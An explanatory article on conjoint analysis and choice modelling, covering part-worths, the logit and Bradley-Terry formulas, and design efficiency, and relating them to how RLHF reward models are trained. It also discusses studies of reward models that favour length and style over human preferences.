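# Conjoint analysis and what it teaches about learning values from comparisons

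## What is conjoint analysis, and what does it share with training a reward model?

Conjoint analysis is a family of survey methods for estimating how much people value each feature of an option. Researchers show people whole options, such as competing phones, medical treatments or election candidates, and ask them to rate, rank or choose among them. A statistical model then estimates the value of each feature from these judgments. According to Bryan Orme's *A Short History of Conjoint Analysis*, the premise is that people cannot reliably express how they weigh separate features, but that a researcher can work out the weights from their judgments of complete products. This premise needs testing, and Orme wrote as an executive of Sawtooth Software, which sells software for conjoint surveys.

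Developers of AI systems now collect very similar data. They ask people, called annotators, to pick the better of two chatbot responses. They use many such picks to fit a reward model, which gives any response a single score, and then train the chatbot to score highly. The formula that links scores to picks is the one conjoint researchers use for choices between two products. Survey researchers therefore have about fifty years of experience with inferring values from comparisons, which AI developers began doing much later.

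### Attributes, levels, profiles and part-worths

Suppose a rail company wants to know what travellers care about on a route between two cities. It settles on three features, or attributes: price, travel time and number of changes. Each attribute has a few possible values, its levels. A profile is a whole journey with one level of each attribute, for example 40 euros, two hours, direct. The survey might yield these estimates for one traveller:

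| Attribute | Level | Part-worth |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 20 euros | +1.0 |
| | 30 euros | 0.0 |
| | 40 euros | −1.0 |
| Travel time | 2 hours | +0.6 |
| | 3 hours | −0.6 |
| Changes | none (direct) | +0.3 |
| | one | −0.3 |

A part-worth is the contribution of one level to the utility, or total value, of a profile. The fast, direct train at 40 euros has a utility of −1.0 + 0.6 + 0.3 = −0.1. A slow train with one change at 20 euros has a utility of 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.3 = +0.1, so this traveller slightly prefers the cheaper train. Part-worths also let us express one attribute in terms of another. Saving an hour adds 1.2 units and saving 10 euros adds 1.0, so an hour is worth about 12 euros to this person. Analysts often report the importance of an attribute, which is the gap in utility between its best and worst levels divided by the sum of these gaps across all attributes. Price accounts for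 2.0 of 3.8 units, or 53%. That figure depends on the levels in the survey. If prices ranged only from 20 to 30 euros, price would look much less important.

Three prices, two travel times and two kinds of connection make twelve profiles, few enough to show in full, but six attributes with four levels each make 4,096. Researchers therefore show a small selection, chosen so that the attributes vary independently, or almost independently, and they can separate the effect of each. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) presents a free survey platform that allows at most six attributes, on the grounds that respondents tire quickly beyond that number. The traditional method also assumes that part-worths can be added up, which Orme counts among its "heroic assumptions."

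### From measurement theory to choice surveys

The name comes from a problem in the theory of measurement. Laying two rods end to end shows that their lengths add, but there is no similar way to combine two preferences, and the physicist Norman Campbell, among others, had concluded that psychological quantities could not be measured scientifically. In 1964 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey proved that an ordering of combinations can be enough for measurement. If a traveller's ranking of all twelve train journeys meets certain consistency conditions, each level can be given a number so that adding up the numbers for each journey reproduces the ranking. One condition is that a traveller who prefers the direct train when both trains cost 20 euros must also prefer it when both cost 40.

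Luce and Tukey's theory did not account for mistakes. Louviere, Flynn and Carson point out in *Discrete Choice Experiments Are Not Conjoint Analysis* (2010) that people's rankings generally violate one or more of its conditions, and that the theory offers no way to decide how many violations are too many.

Market researchers went ahead anyway, with looser methods. Paul Green of the Wharton School and Vithala Rao published the founding marketing paper in 1971. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Green (1986) remembered it as a first attempt to explore what the technique could do. In the early studies, Orme writes, a respondent sorted perhaps 18 cards, each describing one product profile, from best to worst. This worked well up to about six attributes. Researchers soon found that they got slightly better data by asking respondents to rate each card and running an ordinary regression on the ratings.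 Rich Johnson, of the research firm Market Facts, had a client with 28 product features of about five levels each, far too many for a card, so he had respondents rank the combinations of two features at a time.

Commercial software followed in 1985 and introduced the market simulator, which did much to popularize the method among managers. The simulator adds up each respondent's part-worths for every product in a hypothetical market, assumes the respondent buys the product with the highest total, and calculates each product's market share. A manager can change a price and see how the shares change.

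The choice models that AI developers now use have a different origin. In the early 1970s, planners forecast urban travel with "gravity models", which treated the flow of people between two zones of a city much as physics treats the pull between two masses. The economist Daniel McFadden wanted to model each traveller's choice of whether to take the train. As he recounts in Access Magazine, BART, the rail system then under construction around San Francisco, offered a demanding test. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team forecast 6.3%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden adds that the team was partly right for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated both how willing people were to walk to public transport and how much they would still use buses. The close match is therefore weaker evidence for the model than it looks.

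McFadden's models used trips that people had actually made. In 1983 Jordan Louviere and George Woodworth combined this kind of model with the experimental designs of conjoint research, so that respondents chose among invented options. This method is called choice-based conjoint, or the discrete choice experiment. Picking one option from a set feels closer to shopping than rating cards does. But a pick shows only which option the respondent preferred, not by how much, and Orme writes that through the 1980s there was too little information to model each respondent separately. Analysts instead estimated one set of values for a whole group. Easy software and hierarchical Bayes changed this in the 1990s. Hierarchical Bayes is a statistical technique that estimates each person's part-worths with help from everyone else's answers.

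Choice-based conjoint then largely replaced the other forms. In Sawtooth Software's (2022) annual customer survey, it rose from 35% of projects in 2003 to 73% in 2022, while traditional ratings-based conjoint fell from 10% to 2%. The survey covers one vendor's customers, so the shares may not hold for the whole field, though Brauner also calls choice-based conjoint the standard form.

Louviere and colleagues object to using the name "conjoint analysis" for both traditional conjoint analysis and choice experiments. They argue that the traditional method rests on a theory about the behaviour of numbers, while choice experiments rest on a theory about the behaviour of people that includes error from the start. Health economists running choice experiments dropped the word "conjoint" in the late 1990s for this reason. Others kept it. Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train, in *Foundations of Stated Preference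 Elicitation*, use "choice-based conjoint" for surveys in which people choose from hypothetical menus that mimic a market. The distinction has some bearing on AI because reward models descend from the choice-experiment tradition and share its theory of error. Unlike both methods, though, reward modelling doesn't build each option from a list of known attributes.

Conjoint analysis is now widely used well beyond marketing. Brauner lists studies of treatment choices, immigration attitudes, smart-home privacy and care robots. In political science, according to *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025), conjoint surveys have kept spreading since Hainmueller and colleagues formally introduced them to the discipline in 2014. A typical political science task, described in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), requires respondents to pick one of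 two or more candidates whose party, gender, education and region the researcher has drawn at random. Political scientists often report how much a level raises the average chance that people choose a profile, rather than individual part-worths. Growth is recent in some places, such as Iran, where the systematic review *Stated preferences in the Iranian health system* found 20 health studies from 2021 onwards and only three from before 2018.

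### The random utility model and the logit formula

Choice-based conjoint needs a rule that connects utilities to choices, and the rule has to allow for people who do not always pick the option with the highest sum of part-worths. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed one in 1927. In the random utility model, the utility of option $i$ has two parts:

$$U_i = V_i + \varepsilon_i$$

$V_i$ is the fixed part, which in conjoint analysis is the sum of the part-worths, and $\varepsilon_i$ is a random term. The person picks the option with the highest total, so the probability of choosing $i$ is the probability that $V_i + \varepsilon_i$ exceeds $V_j + \varepsilon_j$ for every other option $j$.

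Researchers define the random term differently. Louviere and colleagues use it for every influence on the choice that the researcher has not identified, and note that psychologists also include people's own inconsistency. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) treats it as a private utility that varies between people, added to a public utility that everyone shares. An inconsistent individual and a divided population can produce the same choice percentages, so researchers cannot distinguish them from the formula alone.

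To get numbers out of the model, the analyst must assume a distribution for the random terms. Thurstone used the normal distribution, which leads to what statisticians call the probit model and gives no simple formula for more than two options. McFadden assumed independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which looks much like the normal but is slightly lopsided. The probabilities then take a simple form, the logit model:

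$$P(i) = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}$$

where the sum runs over all the options on offer. Take the expensive train (utility −0.1), the cheap one (+0.1) and a third, direct but slow, at 30 euros (0.0 − 0.6 + 0.3 = −0.3). The exponentials are 0.905, 1.105 and 0.741, and dividing each by their total gives choice probabilities of 33%, 40% and 27%.

With only two options, $i$ and $j$, the formula shortens. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{V_i}$ gives

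$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{V_i}}{e^{V_i} + e^{V_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_i - V_j)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. They gave each item a positive strength $p$ and set the chance that $i$ beats $j$ at $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{V}$ gives the form above. For the expensive train against the cheap one, the difference in $V$ is −0.2, so the expensive train has a 45% chance of being chosen. The odds between these two trains were the same when the third was on offer. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it causes trouble when some options closely resemble each other.

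These formulas depend only on differences in utility. Adding 5 to every option's utility changes no probability, so a utility of 3 means nothing by itself. The size of the differences is meaningful only relative to the random term, so large part-worths can reflect either strong preferences or consistent answers.

### How a reward model uses the same formula

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains an AI system in three steps. The first is to collect comparisons. A language model writes two responses to the same prompt, and an annotator marks the better one. Some developers also allow a tie.

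In the second step the developer fits the reward model. It usually starts from an existing language model, whose final layer, the one that predicts words, gives way to a layer that outputs one number. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $y_w$ and $y_l$ be the winner and the loser of a comparison. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of the annotator's pick, and training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible over all comparisons:

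$$L = -\sum \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))}}$$

A comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the reward model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, and 2.13 if it scores the winner 2 points below, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the procedure as maximum likelihood estimation of a binary logit model, the standard way to analyse a choice survey with two options per question. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the formula as a useful approximation of human preferences that often works well.

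The third step is to train the language model. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model and applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the language model, raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

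The similarity to conjoint analysis is easiest to see when the reward model is linear, meaning that its score is a weighted sum of features. A review from a statistical perspective, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), uses such a model to illustrate the second step. If the features are attribute levels, the weights are part-worths, and the reward model is a choice-based conjoint analysis with two profiles per task. The large networks used in practice replace the weighted sum with a far more flexible function of the text.

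### The two practices side by side

| | Conjoint analysis | Training a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| What people judge | Profiles that a researcher builds from attribute levels | Responses that an AI system writes |
| Who answers | A sample of the people whose preferences are in question, such as buyers, patients or voters | Annotators whom the developer hires, or users of the system |
| How many answers each person gives | A planned number: perhaps 18 cards in early studies, often about a dozen choices now | Anything from one to thousands |
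| Who picks the attributes | The researcher, before the survey | Nobody; the network forms its own features during training |
| What comes out | Part-worths, now often for each person | Usually one scoring function for everybody |
| What the estimate is used for | Forecasting choices, setting prices, designing products, comparing groups | Training an AI system to produce high-scoring responses |

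The row on attributes leaves out a difference in the quality of the evidence. In a train survey, the researcher makes price and travel time vary independently, but nobody does this for a chatbot's responses. A longer response may also be more thorough and sound more confident, and the annotator's choice doesn't show which of these qualities influenced it.

A traveller in a conjoint survey reports which train they would take themselves, whereas an annotator often judges on behalf of the user who might have typed the prompt, and may have pages of the developer's guidelines to follow. The standard reward model then pools all annotators' answers and ignores who gave which, like the choice studies of the 1980s, before survey researchers could estimate each person's values separately.

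Both practices search for options with high estimated value. Some market simulators search millions of product configurations for the best one, but every candidate combines levels that the researcher put in the survey. A language model in training can write any text, including responses unlike any that the annotators compared.

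## How are values worked out from ratings, rankings and choices?

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much people value accuracy and brevity in a chatbot's answers. Each answer is accurate or inaccurate, and short or long, which makes four profiles. The researcher could ask people to rate the profiles, rank them, or choose between two at a time. Each kind of reply needs its own calculation.

### Ratings

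One respondent scores the four answers out of ten:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 9 | 7 |
| Inaccurate | 4 | 2 |

The accurate answers average 8 and the inaccurate ones 3, so accuracy is worth 5 points. The short answers average 6.5 and the long ones 4.5, so brevity is worth 2. The general method behind this arithmetic is least squares regression. The analyst writes each rating as a baseline plus a contribution from each attribute:

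$$\text{rating} = b_0 + b_1 \times \text{accurate} + b_2 \times \text{short} + \text{error}$$

"Accurate" and "short" equal 1 if the answer has that property and 0 if it doesn't. The computer finds the values of $b_0$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Here, the values 2, 5 and 2 reproduce all four ratings exactly, which rarely happens with real people. If this respondent had given the accurate short answer an 8, the estimates for accuracy and brevity would have been 4.5 and 1.5, and the model would have missed every rating by a quarter of a point.

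Conjoint researchers usually shift the part-worths of each attribute so that they add up to zero. This convention is called effects coding, and Brauner follows it too. Accuracy then has part-worths of +2.5 and −2.5, and length has +1 and −1, around an average rating of 5.5. The differences of 5 for accuracy and 2 for length stay the same.

Least squares assumes that the step from 2 to 4 means as much as the step from 7 to 9, which may be false for someone who rarely gives top marks. Ordered logit avoids this assumption by adding cut-points to the random utility model, which divide the utility scale into ratings. A rating of 4 means that the utility fell between the third and fourth cut-points. The model estimates the cut-points together with the part-worths, so the cut-points can be any distance apart. *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Koyejo, presents this as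 the way to handle answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

### Choices

A choice between two answers contains no number, so the analyst works from how often each side wins. Say the accurate answer wins 88% of the pairs that differ only in accuracy, and the short answer wins 73% of the pairs that differ only in length. Turning the logit formula around gives the difference in utility that corresponds to a winning share $p$:

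$$V_i - V_j = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The result is about 2 for accuracy and about 1 for brevity. The model can predict comparisons that nobody has made. An accurate long answer gains 2 over an inaccurate short one for accuracy and loses 1 for length, so it leads by 1 and should win about 73% of the time. An accurate short answer leads an inaccurate long one by 3 and should win 95% of the time. These predictions also test whether the two values simply add up. They could not if the accurate long answer won only half of its contests with the inaccurate short one.

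Most surveys vary several attributes at once, so the analyst can't work out each attribute's value from a separate set of pairs. The general method is maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the part-worths that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose 100 pairs differ only in accuracy, and people chose the accurate answer in 88 of them. The computer tries a value for accuracy, calculates the probability of each choice under the logit formula, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. A value of 1 gives a total of −43.3, a value of 2 gives −36.7 and a value of 3 gives −40.9, so the best estimate is close to 2. With many attributes, the computer adjusts all the part-worths together. *ConjointNet* (2025) calls choice-based conjoint "essentially a linear model", and for such a model the total has only one peak, which the computer can reach from any starting point. Reward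 models are trained to maximise the same total, but their networks are not linear, so a single peak isn't guaranteed.

The method fails if the accurate answer wins every time, because raising the estimated value of accuracy always makes the data slightly more probable. The estimate therefore grows without limit. The usual remedy is to penalise large values, which is called regularisation.

In this example, accuracy is worth 2.5 times as much as brevity when estimated from ratings, and twice as much when estimated from choices. These ratios can be compared, but 5 rating points can't be compared directly with 2 logit units because they are on different scales.

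### Rankings and best-worst answers

The respondent who gave the ratings above would rank the answers in this order: accurate short, accurate long, inaccurate short, inaccurate long. Early conjoint studies often analysed such rankings with monotone regression, which the statistician Joseph Kruskal developed in the 1960s. The computer starts with trial part-worths and adds them up for each profile. If the totals don't follow the respondent's ranking, it finds the smallest changes that would make them follow it, fits new part-worths to the changed totals, and repeats these steps until the fit stops improving.

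The ranking of the four answers shows only that accuracy is worth more than brevity, and brevity more than nothing. Values of 5 and 2 fit this ranking, but so do 50 and 2. A ranking of 18 cards with three or four levels per attribute involves many more trade-offs, which narrows the range of possible values a good deal. But monotone regression has no model of error, so it can't be used to measure how far chance might have moved the estimates.

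The exploded logit, also called the Plackett-Luce model, does have one. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The respondent picks the best of the four answers, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. With logit values of 2 for accuracy and 1 for brevity, the four answers have utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the probability of the full ranking is

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3+e^2+e^1+e^0} \times \frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1+e^0} \times \frac{e^1}{e^1+e^0} \approx 0.64 \times 0.67 \times 0.73 \approx 0.31$$

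Maximum likelihood is then used to estimate the values, as before. One ranking of four options supplies three choices, so researchers can ask fewer questions if respondents choose third place as carefully as first. If they are careless about the options they dislike, the later choices are mostly noise and pull all the estimated values towards zero.

In best-worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere invented in 1987, respondents pick only the best and worst options in a set. A respondent who marks the accurate short answer as best and the inaccurate long one as worst has settled five of the six pairs. The remaining pair is the accurate long answer against the inaccurate short one, the only pair in this example that would show whether accuracy matters more than brevity. Researchers therefore repeat the question with different sets. They can analyse the replies as a logit choice of the best option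 followed by a logit choice of the worst, with the signs of the utilities reversed for the second choice. The most common form of the method doesn't use attributes. Instead, people pick the most and least important items from a list, so they can't call everything important.

### Choosing which options to show

The averages in the ratings example gave clear results because accuracy and length varied independently. Half of the accurate answers and half of the inaccurate ones were short. If the two attributes always changed together, no amount of data could separate their effects. If they usually change together, separating their effects is possible but takes more ratings. In a regression on two attributes with correlation $\rho$, the variance of each estimated effect is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.9, the researcher needs more than five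 times as many ratings for the same precision.

An orthogonal design is a selection of profiles in which the attributes are uncorrelated. Researchers used to take these designs from printed catalogues. Keith Chrzan and Bryan Orme give an example in Sawtooth Software's conference proceedings (2000). Four attributes with three levels each make 81 possible profiles. Nine well-chosen ones are enough to estimate the value of every level, because each level of one attribute appears exactly once with each level of every other attribute.

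The saving depends on the assumption that values add up. Suppose the chatbot survey adds a third attribute, a friendly or neutral tone, and shows only four of the eight combinations:

| Answer | Tone | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, short | Friendly | 9 |
| Accurate, long | Neutral | 5 |
| Inaccurate, short | Neutral | 3 |
| Inaccurate, long | Friendly | 3 |

This design is orthogonal. The respondent doesn't care about tone, and values brevity only in accurate answers, where it is worth 4 points. But the friendly answers average 6 and the neutral ones 4, so the analysis will assign a friendly tone a value of 2 points. The researcher has to show more combinations to detect an interaction, which is when the value of one attribute depends on another.

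Small orthogonal designs don't exist for every survey, for instance if attributes have different numbers of levels or some combinations are impossible. Computers then search for the most informative design available, and the usual criterion is D-optimality. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a D-optimal design as the set of proportions $\pi(x)$ in which to show the options $x$, each written as a list of feature values, that maximises

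$$\log \det \left( \sum_x \pi(x)\, x x^\top \right)$$

The determinant (det) is a single number that grows as the features spread out and is zero if some feature is an exact combination of the others. The determinant is $1-\rho^2$ for two attributes coded +1 and −1 whose levels appear equally often, where $\rho$ is the correlation between them. D-efficiency uses the determinant to compare a design with a reference design. A design that is 80% as efficient as the reference needs 25% more answers for the same precision.

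Chrzan and Orme used simulated respondents to compare ways of building choice surveys. In a survey with four three-level attributes, drawing profiles at random was only 68% as efficient as the best methods. The best methods avoided showing the same level twice in one question, since we can't learn someone's preference about length from a question in which every answer is short. For estimating many interactions, though, random drawing did slightly better than those methods.

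They also found that banning combinations makes a design less efficient. In an example with three processor speeds and three memory sizes for a computer, banning two of the nine combinations left the best design only 64.5% as efficient as an unrestricted one. Clients often ask for such bans because a computer with a slow processor and a large memory looks unrealistic, but these combinations make it possible to separate the effect of processor speed from that of memory size.

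The number of levels an attribute has also affects how important it appears. Marco Hoogerbrugge, in the same Sawtooth Software volume, found in commercial studies that attributes with more than two levels came out clearly more important than attributes with two, even if the extremes were the same. The effect was doubtful among attributes that all had three or more levels. A researcher can therefore raise the apparent importance of length by adding medium-length answers to the survey.

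### Utility balance

The information in a choice also depends on how uncertain the result is. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, set out the formula for pairs of options under a linear Bradley-Terry model. A pair contributes the product of its feature differences, multiplied by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that one option wins. The second factor is largest at 0.25, when the pair is evenly matched. In the running example it takes these values:

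| Pair | Favourite's chance of winning | $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate short against inaccurate long | 95% | 0.045 |
| Accurate against inaccurate, same length | 88% | 0.105 |
| Short against long, same accuracy | 73% | 0.197 |
| Accurate long against inaccurate short | 73% | 0.197 |

Both attributes differ in the top and bottom rows, but the bottom pair has more than four times the weight of the top one. Almost everyone prefers an answer that is better in every way, so asking about it reveals little. Matching options so that their total values are close is called utility balance, and it explains another result in the Sawtooth Software volume. Chrzan and Orme found that if people like speed and memory, banning the computers that are best on both or worst on both raises efficiency by 22%. The bans that clients tend to request remove the balanced combinations and lower efficiency by 34%.

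In practice the benefit seems to be small. Jon Pinnell, also writing in the Sawtooth Software volume, took choices from four surveys and estimated part-worths separately from the closely matched questions and the lopsided ones. Part-worths from the closely matched questions predicted other choices better in all four surveys, but by only 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in two. The closely matched questions were also a little harder to answer. In one survey, people took 15 seconds over them instead of 13 and refused all the options 14% of the time instead of 9%.

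### Questions that adapt to the answers

One person may find two options about equally attractive while another strongly prefers one of them, and the researcher doesn't know anyone's values in advance. Researchers can use adaptive surveys to estimate those values during the interview. Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, a program from the 1980s, used each person's earlier answers to construct pairs of options that the person should find almost equally attractive.

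Polyhedral methods, which Olivier Toubia and colleagues developed in the early 2000s, represent the possible values as a geometric shape and use each answer to shrink it. Suppose accuracy and brevity could each be worth anything from 0 to 10, so that every possible pair of values is a point in a square. If the respondent prefers an accurate long answer to an inaccurate short one, accuracy must be worth more than brevity, which rules out half of the square. The estimate is the centre of the remaining triangle, at about 6.7 for accuracy and 3.3 for brevity. With ten part-worths, the shape is a ten-dimensional polyhedron, and the computer looks for the question whose answer will cut it roughly in half across its longest direction. This narrows the possibilities quickly, but a careless answer can rule out the true values, so later versions treat each answer as probably correct instead of certain.

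Adaptive choice-based conjoint, commercial software from the late 2000s, imitates the way people shop. The respondent first builds a preferred product from the available levels, then sees similar products and marks which ones are real possibilities. A respondent who keeps rejecting long answers, for example, is asked whether length is a deal-breaker. If it is, the software stops showing long answers. The respondent then chooses among the remaining products in ordinary choice questions.

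Such rules can remove too much. In the Sawtooth Software volume, Sue York and Geoff Hall tested a custom-made survey that asked people which brands and package sizes they would never buy. In later choices, 9% picked a brand they had ruled out, and 29% picked a package size they had ruled out.

Adaptive questioning can also bias the estimates even if every answer is honest, because errors in early answers affect which questions come next. Suppose a respondent values brevity at 2 points, and each answer is equally likely to be 2 points too high or 2 points too low, so the first answer is 0 or 4. The program chooses questions whose options seem about equally attractive to the respondent, so it asks again only if the first answer is 0, which suggests indifference. It keeps a first answer of 4, but averages a first answer of 0 with a second answer of 0 or 4, which gives 1 on average. Over many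 respondents, the average estimate for brevity is halfway between 4 and 1, or 2.5, which is half a point too high. Accuracy, worth 5 points, gets a first answer of 3 or 7. Neither suggests indifference, so the program doesn't ask again, and the average estimate stays at 5. Brevity therefore seems to be worth half as much as accuracy, when it is really worth two fifths as much.

John Hauser and Olivier Toubia showed in 2005 that balanced adaptive questions tend to distort real surveys in this direction, raising small part-worths relative to large ones. In their data the distortion was about as large as ordinary response error. Qing Liu, Thomas Otter and Greg Allenby replied in 2007 that a Bayesian analysis needs no correction as long as it includes every answer that influenced the choice of questions. This defence holds for analysts who keep all the answers and model them correctly, but many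 surveys use early answers only to pick later questions.

Adaptive Conjoint Analysis was known to often understate the importance of price, which fits the pattern. In the Sawtooth Software volume, Peter Williams and Denis Kilroy studied 969 respondents and had to double the estimated price effects for moderately price-sensitive people and slightly more than quadruple them for the most price-sensitive group. They suspected several other causes, including poor wording and overlap between attributes, so the study doesn't show how much of the fault came from the choice of questions.

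### What happens without a design

Reward models learn from responses whose accuracy and length nobody has varied independently, or even labelled. Suppose annotators give 2 points for accuracy and 1 for brevity, but every pair in the dataset sets an accurate long answer against an inaccurate short one. The annotators choose the accurate long answer 73% of the time, and the reward model learns that the difference in value is 1. A model that ignores accuracy and gives 1 point for length fits these choices equally well, and more data of the same kind can't rule it out. But it would be wrong about a choice between an inaccurate long answer and an accurate short one. The annotators would choose the short answer 95% of the time, whereas the length-only model would give the long answer a 73% chance. A reward model trained on this data could therefore reward length even though the annotators prefer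 brevity.

Real data are less extreme, but length is hard to separate from quality in them too. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed the public PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 people from around the world rated 29,347 chatbot responses from 1 to 100. Up to four language models answered each opening prompt, and the analysis compared responses to the same prompt on twelve text features. Length had the strongest association with the ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.6 more points, compared with 3.7 for relevance to the prompt and almost nothing for words of caution. The participants had earlier rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and helpfulness, but had not been asked about length.

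These people may prefer long answers for their length or for the information they contain. Chen and colleagues found that people perceived longer responses as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. Their text-based measure of information, a count of numbers and capitalised words, had almost no connection with perceived factuality, so the regression couldn't separate the effect of length from that of factual content. An experiment that varied only length would answer the question more directly.

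### What SEAL found inside a reward model

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) added the missing labels to 160,800 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset by having GPT-4 Turbo mark every response for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the values the dataset was meant to teach. The other 17, which they call spoiler features, included eloquence and positive sentiment. They then regressed the reward model's scores on the features, with a separate baseline for each prompt. Each coefficient, or feature imprint, is in effect a part-worth, with the reward model in place of the survey respondent.

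The study compared a small open-source reward model before and after training on this dataset. Harmless responses scored 0.85 points lower than harmful ones before training and 2.09 points higher after it, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training therefore moved the model's scores towards the intended values, but style still raised them considerably.

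After training, the reward model still gave the higher score to the response that humans had rejected in 26% of pairs, down from 43% before training. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the dataset. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of the pairs. It agreed with the human labels in only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had disagreed with them both before and after training, compared with 86% where the reward model had agreed with them both times. The human labels in the pairs where the reward model disagreed both times could be mistaken, or the two AI systems could be making the same mistake.

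The imprints come from regression on data that nobody designed, so an effect credited to one feature may belong to another that is correlated with it. Revel and colleagues dropped any feature whose correlation with the others would have inflated the variance of its estimate more than fivefold, but this check cannot detect features that were never labelled. They also tested the reward model more directly by having a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The share of pairs in which the reward model agreed with the humans fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they followed, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. When the preferred response became less positive, the odds that the model would switch from agreeing with the humans to disagreeing rose by 13%.

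### Pairs that differ in one attribute

Researchers can also use rewriting to make the controlled comparisons that ordinary preference data lack. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) created pairs of responses that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Because a language model tends to change other things when it rewrites a text, they had it add the feature to each response and then remove it from the result, so that both versions in the comparison were rewrites. They used 100 pairs per feature, and three people and four reward models judged each pair.

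The reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs for vagueness and jargon, but in only about 15% for list formatting. Across the five features, the presence of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with human preference and +0.36 with a reward model's preference. People mildly disliked these features on average, while the model favored them, much as in the invented example of the reward model that learned to favor length. The training data offer a partial explanation. When only one of two responses had list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and for jargon the figure was 54.4%. The models seem to have turned the weak pattern for jargon into a strong preference.

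Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the models with extra pairs in which the losing response had been rewritten to contain the unwanted feature. On average, conflict with human judgments fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. For list formatting, though, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models had already favored lists as much as the human judges did and the extra training reduced that preference too far.

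Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, instead changed the qualities that should matter. In their method, Crome, a language model lists the qualities of a good answer to the question, such as factual accuracy, and then improves or worsens one at a time. The reward model trains on these pairs along with the original ones. Improving an answer often makes it longer too, so the reward model could still learn to favour length. Crome therefore also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties, because neither answers it. This trains the reward model not to favour the longer or better formatted answer.

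RewardBench tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Crome, a method for making reward models robust, raised the accuracy of a Bradley-Terry model built on Google's Gemma-2-9B from 79.1% to 85.5% on this test. An earlier method reached 83.5% overall but did better than Crome on the difficult chat questions.

These methods require deciding which attributes should count. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) treats response length and style as factors with no influence on the true reward, and requires the score to be insensitive to them. That would be a mistake for the respondent at the start of this section, for whom brevity was worth 2 of the 7 points between the best and worst answers. A conjoint researcher would vary length independently and estimate its value, which might be zero.

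Some developers' tools already borrow from conjoint design. Shen and colleagues used D-optimality to decide which pairs of responses to send to annotators, with features taken from the last layer of the reward model. They compared eight selection methods on two datasets with responses from three language models, and the two D-optimal versions learned the most from a given number of labels. Existing reward models stood in for the human annotators, so the experiment left out the extra difficulty people have with closely matched pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that such methods often treat the network as approximately linear, and that researchers have not fully studied how good this approximation is. The method is also limited to the responses it is given, and if these include no accurate short answers and no inaccurate long ones, no selection rule can separate accuracy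 from length.

Someone would have to write the missing answers, but language models now make this easier. Brauner's survey platform can already use a language model to turn each profile of attribute levels into a short text for respondents to compare. A developer could use the same method to produce all four kinds of answer to the same question and ask annotators to choose among them. People would still need to check the texts, because a model may remove a fact when it shortens an answer.

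## Which way of asking predicts later choices best?

Ratings, rankings and choices can yield different part-worths. To compare the formats, researchers leave some questions, called holdout tasks, out of the estimation and check how well the part-worths predict the answers. Holdout tasks nearly always ask for a choice among several profiles.

Researchers score the predictions in two ways. For the hit rate, they add up each respondent's part-worths for each profile, predict that the respondent will pick the profile with the highest total, and count how often they are right. For the share error, they predict what percentage of the whole sample will pick each profile, and average the gaps between the predicted and actual percentages. A model can do badly on the first score and well on the second. Suppose half of a sample prefers short chatbot answers, the other half prefers long ones, and a model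 predicts the wrong preference for every person. Its hit rate is zero, but its share error is also zero because it still predicts a 50:50 split.

The scores also react differently if all the part-worths are too large or too small. An accurate long answer that leads an inaccurate short one by 1 logit unit should win 73% of the time. Doubling every part-worth raises the lead to 2 and the predicted share to 88%, but it doesn't change the predicted winner or the hit rate. This matters because Louviere, Fox and Moore (1993), in *Cross-task validity comparisons of stated preference choice models*, found that logit models estimated from several preference measures gave the same attribute effects apart from such a rescaling. If that were true everywhere, the format would affect hit rates mainly by making the estimates more or less precise.

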